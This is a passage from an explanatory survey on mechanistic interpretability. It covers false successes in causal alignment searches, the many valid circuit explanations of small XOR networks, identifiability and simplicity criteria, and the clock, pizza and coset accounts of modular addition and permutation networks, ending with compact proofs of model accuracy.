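Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often searches rely on hidden pathways by planting some in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behavior, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. One task was to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions that distributed alignment search found on this task got most of their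 effect from the planted pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where GPT-2 small has a strong signal of its own, the share was at most 7% in that model but up to 76% in the largest one.

Measuring distance from natural states didn't expose these false successes. On the "he" or "she" task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were, by two standard measures. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that forced each neuron in the later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test separated false successes from genuine ones well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It was much less reliable for the fourth kind of pathway, which kept every neuron within its range and made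 only the combination of their values unusual.

In models without planted pathways, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, with one exception. When a search in Qwen2.5-7B excluded the most obvious directions, the test flagged about 30% of the successes on the verb task. This suggests that the standard searches seldom rely on neurons with abnormal activity. But when Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways of the fourth kind, they caught at most 2.6% of the false successes. The test might therefore also miss a map that moves a model between two ordinary-looking states, as a parasite feature can.

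## Small XOR networks that fit many algorithms

Even after researchers exclude every contrived mapping, several algorithms may still fit a network under simple, reasonable mappings. Méloux and colleagues measured how often this happens in networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate.

Their main example was exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that the inputs are not both 1, check that at least one of them is, and output 1 if both checks pass. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes. Both procedures always give the right answer, but their intermediate values can differ. For the inputs 0 and 0, the first procedure's intermediate values are 1 and 0, while the second's are both 0.

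### Two ways to search

Researchers look for a network's algorithm in one of two ways. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its components do. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small this way. Others start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its variables, for example by using distributed alignment search.

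Méloux and colleagues tried both orders on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting with circuits, they removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold that divides its activations into 0s and 1s. An interpretation was valid if each neuron's gate, applied to the values of the neurons feeding into it, produced that neuron's value. The circuits averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

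Starting with algorithms, they tested only the two procedures described above. Both reached perfect IIA in the same network, and there were 159 ways of assigning their variables to neurons.

Some of the interpretations counted in these totals barely differ. In a second network of the same size, two of the listed interpretations differ only in what a neuron would do if the inputs were both 1 and both 0, which can't happen. That network also shows that fitting more than one algorithm is far from fitting any algorithm at all. The researchers tested it against 56 formulas for XOR, and only four fitted. All four check whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, and two of them just repeat one of the checks. None of the four is the procedure that looks for an input that is the only 1.

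Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm's variables, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

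The researchers also found multiple explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, though they don't report how many. This differs from a probe's success on a random language model, because a network that computes a gate by luck still computes it somehow, so it is reasonable to look for its algorithm. The result does show that training isn't the cause of the multiple explanations.

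### One circuit with two readings

One circuit in the second network has two first-layer neurons that both have their highest activation when the inputs are 0 and 0, and their lowest when the inputs are 1 and 1. The table gives the ranges implied by the thresholds that Méloux and colleagues list.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Neuron in the next layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | above 0.151 | 0 |
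| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | below 0.151 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | above 0.151 | 0 |

On one reading, we set the first neuron's threshold at −0.003, so it gives 1 unless both inputs are 1 (NAND). We set the second neuron's threshold at 0.693, so it gives 1 only if both inputs are 0 (NOR). The neuron in the next layer gives 0 when the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, that is, when exactly one input is 1. The output reverses this value.

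On the other reading, we set the thresholds at 0.321 and 0.230, and the two neurons swap roles, so the first is now NOR and the second is NAND. The rest of the circuit works as before, with the same number of gates.

As with the device that has low, middle and high voltages, both readings group neighbouring states, so neither is gerrymandered.

An interchange intervention could distinguish the two readings. Suppose the base inputs are 0 and 0, the source inputs are 0 and 1, and we copy only the first neuron's activation from the source run into the base run. If that neuron is NAND, its value is 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 0. If it is NOR, its value falls from 1 to 0 while the second neuron still gives 1, so the output should change to 1. The network can't produce both outputs, so at least one reading would fail. The search that started with circuits accepted both readings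 because it compared only activations from ordinary runs. But interventions don't always distinguish between algorithms, since both procedures in the first network had perfect IIA.

### Two inputs that are always equal

The causal test can also attribute an output to the wrong input. Suppose a system has two inputs and copies each one to a separate middle variable. The output copies the first middle variable, so the second input has no effect on the output. Suppose the inputs are always equal, so the system only receives 0, 0 or 1, 1.

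Suppose an algorithm copies its single input to a middle variable and then to the output. We match the algorithm's input to the system's second input, and its middle variable to the system's first middle variable. In ordinary runs everything matches, because all the values are 0 or all are 1. Interventions on the middle variable also give matching results. For example, if the inputs are 0, 0 and we set the system's first middle variable to 1, the output becomes 1, as it would in the algorithm.

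The mapping therefore passes, although it attributes the output to an input that has no effect on it. The mistake appears only when the inputs differ. For the inputs (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0, but the system outputs 1.

Restricting the account to cases where the inputs are equal would make its predictions correct, but it would still be wrong about which input produces the output. Language tasks can easily contain couplings of this kind. In ordinary name-picking prompts, for example, the giver is always the person whose name occurs twice.

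Checking more inputs helps only with those inputs. If an algorithm fits a system on a finite list of inputs, we can always describe another system that behaves identically on that list but differently on the next input. So extending the algorithm claim to new inputs always requires an assumption about how the system generalises.

### Queries, candidates and errors

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of data could, in principle, determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to explanations of networks. Researchers first choose a set of queries, such as "What is the output if we set this neuron to 1?", and decide how much weight each one has. They also choose a class of admissible explanations and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation *e* is then

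*L*(*e*) = average over queries *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*)

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. IIA fits this scheme, with interchange interventions as the queries and ways of aligning an algorithm with the network as the explanations. *D* is 0 if the outputs match and 1 otherwise, so *L* is 1 minus the IIA.

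Researchers can't make an explanation unique by testing it on fewer queries. Suppose at least one explanation answers all of ten queries correctly. Every explanation that does so also answers any seven of them correctly, so dropping three queries rules out none of these explanations and may admit others that failed only on those three. In the puzzle about equal inputs, the missing queries were the ones with unequal inputs.

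Widening the class of explanations has a similar effect, because it can add perfect explanations but cannot remove any. Allowing every invertible alignment map gives the setting of the triviality theorem. Narrowing the class can leave a single perfect explanation, but only by assuming that the excluded ones don't count. Rejecting one of two algorithms, for example, does not show that a third would fail.

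### Choosing the smallest explanation

Many researchers would break a tie by choosing the explanation with the fewest parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example where this goes wrong. A system copies its input *X* to two components, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking only the output on ordinary inputs. Then *A* alone, *B* alone, and the two together all pass.

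Minimality rules out the circuit with both components and leaves a tie between *A* and *B*. No preference that treats the two alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the system unchanged. But only the circuit with both components matches the system under interventions. If *X* is 0 and we set *A* to 1, the system outputs 1, but the circuit containing only *B* predicts 0. The circuit containing only *A* fails in the corresponding way when we set *B* to 1.

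Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparse circuits could not single out one explanation for the XOR networks. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an equally accurate account.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take a broader set of tie-breakers from the philosophy of science. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and even a single kind can depend on the vocabulary. For example, if we may use only AND, OR and NOT, the XOR procedure that starts with "not both" needs four gates and the other needs five. If "not both" and "only this one" each count as a single gate, both need three.

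Another of their criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. An explanation with many adjustable parts that barely improve its fit to the data does badly on this criterion. But two different explanations can each score higher than any slightly edited version of themselves, so the criterion may not decide between them. The two readings of the XOR circuit are mirror images, and a measure that ignores the order of the neurons will score them equally.

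Fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that were not available when it was proposed, is a more useful criterion for algorithm claims. Unlike a count of gates, it can expose the mistake about the equal inputs if the new data include unequal ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, a method that converts an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Simplicity has a concrete role in this method, because a simplification that misses something important weakens the guarantee. When they wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

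### Many circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of components. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 4,096 subsets. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied in the neurons' activations from the simpler question about the main character. In 28 cases across three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, for example "Simba" instead of "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

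Often, only a few of the 12 neurons were needed to switch the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it. The neurons' separate effects roughly added up, so any combination with a large enough total effect would switch the answer. Finding two such subsets therefore doesn't show that the model had two algorithms. If this explanation is right, non-overlapping subsets should be more common when the model is less confident, because a smaller effect is then enough to switch its answer. They occurred in 13 of the 15 less confident cases and 4 of the 13 more confident ones, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

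*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits do different things. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers ran an automated circuit search on separate groups of common and rare words, repeating each search three times, and found 75 circuits across five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. A core of connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

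The tests could detect real differences. When the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits differed in both their parts and their effects. So a difference in parts is not enough to show a difference in algorithm. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* doesn't justify assuming that circuits with different parts implement the same algorithm. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers analyse a model and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

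Some of the variation comes from the search itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran standard circuit-search methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama, repeatedly resampling the examples and changing the settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits. A researcher who runs such a search only once can't tell whether another run would return a different circuit.

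### Experiments that separate rival accounts

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to state what operation a component performs and then design interventions for which competing accounts predict different results. Swapping the first neuron of the XOR circuit is one such intervention. Finding the right experiment is harder in a large network, where different pathways may be active on different inputs.

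The kind of intervention matters as much as the number. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27%. The effect carried over to new questions, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons being active, but there was no evidence that they carried anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. The zeroing result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that they held the answer.

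He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network. They consider all the possible mechanisms under which the claim would be false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the true mechanism. Let *D*\* be the average evidence against that mechanism from one intervention, under the best choice of experiments. To establish the claim with an error probability of at most α, one needs on average at least

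ln(1/α) / *D*\*

interventions. For an error probability of 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a *D*\* of 0.01 requires at least 300 interventions. If *D*\* is 0, no number is enough. For example, they describe a network with feedback and one without it that give identical outputs after a certain delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

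They also trained 30 networks on a longer version of XOR, in which the network reads a series of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 were always right. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Interventions could therefore distinguish networks that were equally accurate but organised differently.

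In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits. Many such claims are modest, for instance that some group of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer. Several groups can satisfy a claim like this, so researchers can establish it without finding a unique circuit. But it doesn't specify an algorithm, so two networks could satisfy it while taking different steps.

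### One true account or several useful ones

Realists believe a network has one real explanation, whether or not current methods can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the network's "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's at every layer.

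A realist has a good reply to the two readings of the XOR circuit. Both neurons have three levels, which show whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. Each reading discards some of this information because Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued variables. An account in which each neuron's level represents the number of 1s would be more accurate than either reading and would remove the tie between NAND and NOR.

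This reply won't work in every case. Requiring an algorithm's intermediate states to match the network's closely doesn't tell us which mapping to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do with it. A realist who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that favours it over its rivals, so realism doesn't remove the need for identifiability.

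Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, where physicists use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation, whichever is more convenient. The two formulations describe the world in different terms but give the same experimental predictions.

The comparison holds only for explanations that agree about everything their users care about. NAND and NOR predict different results when we swap the first neuron, and the equal-inputs account fails as soon as the inputs differ. A pragmatist who wants to control a network or use it on new inputs therefore has a practical reason to look for experiments that distinguish the candidates. If they find none, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations. A safety assessor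 could then check whether any of them predicts dangerous behaviour.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers can sometimes ask whether two networks work the same way without first deciding how they work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other, so researchers don't have to choose among several descriptions of the same process.

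The researchers first make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to its behaviour, so each variant should still use the original's algorithm. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If the two networks work differently, each should be closer to its own variants than to the other network, which gives a score of 0. If they work in the same way, this should happen only about half the time, which gives a score of 1.

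To check the method, the researchers wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm and compared them in pairs. Pairs with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01, so the scores also reflected that some of the algorithms were related.

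They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-picking task. Earlier circuit studies had concluded that GPT-2 models of different sizes solve it one way and Pythia models another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small Pythia model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

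Non-uniqueness still partly affects the method. To make the variants for the name-picking task, the researchers altered components outside the circuits that the earlier studies had found. If they had used a different but equally accurate circuit, other components would have counted as safe to alter, and the variants and scores might have been different.

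## Networks that add in modular arithmetic and the rival accounts of how

Some claims about a network's algorithm are specific enough that other researchers can check them against the network's weights and dispute them. The best-studied examples are about small networks that do modular addition. This means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock.

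### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out an algorithm from its weights. On their account, the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. It turns a number *a* into the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how far apart on the circle neighbouring numbers lie. The network then combines the points for *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

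cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score of *c* = sum over several frequencies of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or a multiple of the modulus, so every cosine is 1 and the score is as high as it can be.

On a clock face with a frequency of 1, each hour takes up 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but the wrong answer 2 scores 0.87, and with a modulus of 113 the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the gap. For example, we can add a second circle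 with a frequency of 5, where each hour takes up 150 degrees. The answer 1 then scores 2 in total, the answer 2 scores 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

### Evidence from the weights and from training

With a modulus of 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, and found that the weights encoding the inputs use only six of them significantly. Later parts of the network use only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the network's 512 neurons to its answers consist almost entirely of waves at these five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the weights' size left over. These weights combine the neurons' activations into ten weighted sums. Each sum closely follows cos *w*(*a* + *b*) or sin *w*(*a* + *b*) at one of the five frequencies, and that wave accounts for 93% to 98% of the sum's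 variation.

Like an alignment map, the Fourier transform changes how a network is described, but it is the same for every network with this modulus, so researchers can't adjust it until a network appears to fit. Random weights would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The decoder also computes very little, because the network's own output weights compute the sums.

The researchers found further evidence by removing frequencies from the scores and measuring the network's loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers higher probability. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from a simple formula that uses one frequency per neuron. This raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

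The algorithm also helped explain an odd feature of training. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used two measures to find out what had happened before the jump. The first was the loss with the network restricted to its five final frequencies, and the second was the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss on new pairs stayed flat, but the first measure began to fall and the second rose. The network was therefore already replacing memorised answers with the rotation algorithm. The jump came when it discarded the remaining memorised answers, a change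 the training procedure encouraged by penalising large weights.

Nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump, because they depend on the frequencies of the finished network. But a description fitted only to the finished network could easily have failed to fit earlier stages of training, and this one revealed a gradual change that was not visible in the accuracy.

### Adding by averaging

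*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the clock and described a rival, the pizza. The pizza also starts with two points on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the direction of half past twelve. So does the midpoint of 10 and 3, although it is much closer to the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding the right slice of a pizza.

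Since the two ends of a line stand for the same answer, the network has to ignore the sign of the midpoint's coordinates. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. In a simple version of the algorithm, the network calculates

α = |cos *wa* + cos *wb*|/2 − |sin *wa* + sin *wb*|/2

and a second number, β, from the same formula with both angles reduced by 45 degrees. For 10 and 3, α is 0.18 and β is 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27 degrees, closer to 1 o'clock than to any other hour. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this calculation. The resulting scores are approximately

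|cos *w*(*a* − *b*)/2| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

which is the clock's score for one frequency multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. With a frequency of 1, the right answer scores 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, whereas a clock would give it a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza fails completely if the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the answers are 6 and 8. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

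Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention, which can weight the two inputs differently, and the other has constant attention, which always weights them equally. The first measure in the table, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to each input's representation would affect the scores. It is 100% if the effects are always the same, as they should be in the pizza algorithm. The second, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and higher if that difference matters less.

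| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers restricted the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores on each circle, and the clock formula for about 75%.

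The clock formula's 75% shows that a formula can fit quite well even if it describes the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same problem with artificial scores that follow one algorithm exactly. The waves of either algorithm accounted for 81% of the variation in the other's scores. Checking whether adding the pizza's waves to the clock's improves the fit is more informative. Adding them improved the fit by 19 percentage points for artificial pizza scores, but never by more than 0.12 for the trained networks in that study.

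### Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of transformer use different algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, and examined the numbers that enter the first layer of neurons. For most neurons, the incoming number is close to

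cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that training has given to that neuron. If the two shifts are equal, we can rewrite the sum as

cos φ (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) − sin φ (sin *wa* + sin *wb*)

A group of such neurons then receives only two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two input points. This sum is twice the midpoint, so the neurons receive what the pizza algorithm would give them. If the shifts vary independently, the neurons receive four quantities that preserve both input points separately. In both cases, the neurons lack the point for *a* + *b*, which they would receive if attention had already carried out the clock's multiplication.

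In both kinds of transformer, the shifts were usually nearly equal. The researchers also downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples. In both networks, including the supposed clock, two quantities accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons that share a frequency.

Much of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues still holds despite this result, because it concerns what happens after the neurons. Setting negative numbers to zero can produce the products in the trigonometric identities even if attention has only added the inputs together. The new result mainly undermines the claim that attention does the multiplying. That claim is still partly true, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention receive a term in *a* + *b*.

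In the new tests, gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of transformer fairly well, though neither of the old measures worked for every network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think both measures actually detect whether neurons give the two inputs different shifts, which is a matter of degree. This could also explain why the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. Those networks clearly aren't pizzas, but their high values may mean only that their neurons give the two inputs different shifts, not that the networks multiply the inputs before they reach the neurons.

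McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a broader description that covers both algorithms. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

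A neuron whose wave repeats every seven numbers could pick out the first list exactly. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such lists, but a neuron can still be active for all answers that lie in one part of its circle. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets. Different frequencies group the answers differently, and the right answer best fits all the groups. A few frequencies should be enough. By their theorem, if we choose four frequencies at random for a modulus of 113, the right answer will score 4 and, at least half the time, lead every other answer by more than 0.4. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in networks of several designs, as the theory predicts.

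This description is not trivial, because it excludes networks that memorise their answers or use far more frequencies. But it covers both the clock and the pizza by leaving out how the neurons calculate. With this description alone, we could estimate how many frequencies a network needs, but could not predict that a pizza restricted to one circle will fail on opposite numbers.

### Combining shuffles

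A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five cards, for example, can be reordered in 120 ways. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The permutations of a set form a mathematical structure called a group, as do the numbers under modular addition, so researchers hoped that one algorithm would cover both tasks.

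*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the rotation algorithm. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small table of numbers, and multiplying two rotations' matrices gives the matrix of the combined rotation. Shuffles have similar sets of matrices, called representations. On this account, the network converts both shuffles into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. The main evidence was that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one kind of matrix.

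Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task with the same network design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons respond only to which coset a shuffle belongs to. One coset, for example, is the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 2.

One of their neurons helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place *i*, and the second moves the card in some place *j* to place 1, so the combined shuffle moves a card from 5 to 1 exactly when *i* = *j*.

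| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first shuffle, for *i* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the second shuffle, for *j* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two contributions cancel only if *i* = *j*. If their sum is positive, the neuron is active, which rules out a move from 5 to 1. The neuron outputs zero both when the sum is negative and when the contributions cancel, and a second neuron with the signs reversed distinguishes these two cases. Together, the answers for all 25 combinations of starting place and final place identify the shuffle.

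In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of the same weights. The matrices from the first account rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. A neuron that responds to where a permutation sends one of these vectors has weights built from those matrices, and it responds the same way to all permutations in the same coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any pattern of weights with both properties must have this form. They also described how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account had fully explained.

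Their account explained a puzzling result from the first study, where networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first kind and ten for the second. Since the network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, the first kind takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

Interventions had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had altered the network's activations to test their claim that it used the coset algorithm, and the results were consistent with that claim. But Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the tests on a network that could not have been using that algorithm.

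### Proofs that use the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the compact proofs that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour. One can always prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, but this takes a lot of calculation and requires no understanding of how the network works. An explanation of the network therefore counts as better if it makes the proof shorter.

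Gross and colleagues tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The table gives the average accuracy that each of three kinds of proof could guarantee.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
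| Use the network's separate pathways to check fewer cases | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs gave weaker guarantees because they had to use worst-case bounds for everything the explanation left out. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

Wu and colleagues require the program that checks the proof to give a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so a false or contrived explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy above the network's true accuracy. The alignment maps that made random language models pass the causal test wouldn't help, because they specify what happens after artificial interventions, while the proof has to establish what the weights do with ordinary inputs. Even if a mapping contained the right answers, the program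 would still have to check that the network gives them.

For the networks that combine shuffles, the program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the ideal network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, so the program needs to run it only once instead of 14,400 times.

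They tested 100 networks. Running every input through a network took 2.20 seconds on average and proved that the network was always right. Proofs based on the researchers' explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 45 of the networks did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the necessary pairs of vectors were missing. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore led the researchers to networks they didn't yet understand.

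Proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. Wu and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence against the account, because whoever writes a proof must first make the informal explanation precise, and may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in doing so. A weak guarantee may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right proof, though a strong one is good evidence for an explanation.

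The method has also helped explain how networks do modular addition. Wu and colleagues describe work by Chun Hei Yip and others, who found that the neurons in these networks approximate an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. This finding explained a step that earlier accounts had not, and it allowed much faster proofs about the network's errors.

Guarantees are much harder to prove for larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that they could safely simplify one product of several matrices, but when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up in a network, so a proof would have to allow for the worst case. *Interactions Between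 Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies researchers' writing these proofs by hand as another bottleneck. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates part of the work by searching for circuits with guaranteed properties, but the programs that check those guarantees still can't handle the most advanced models.

### What the weights leave open

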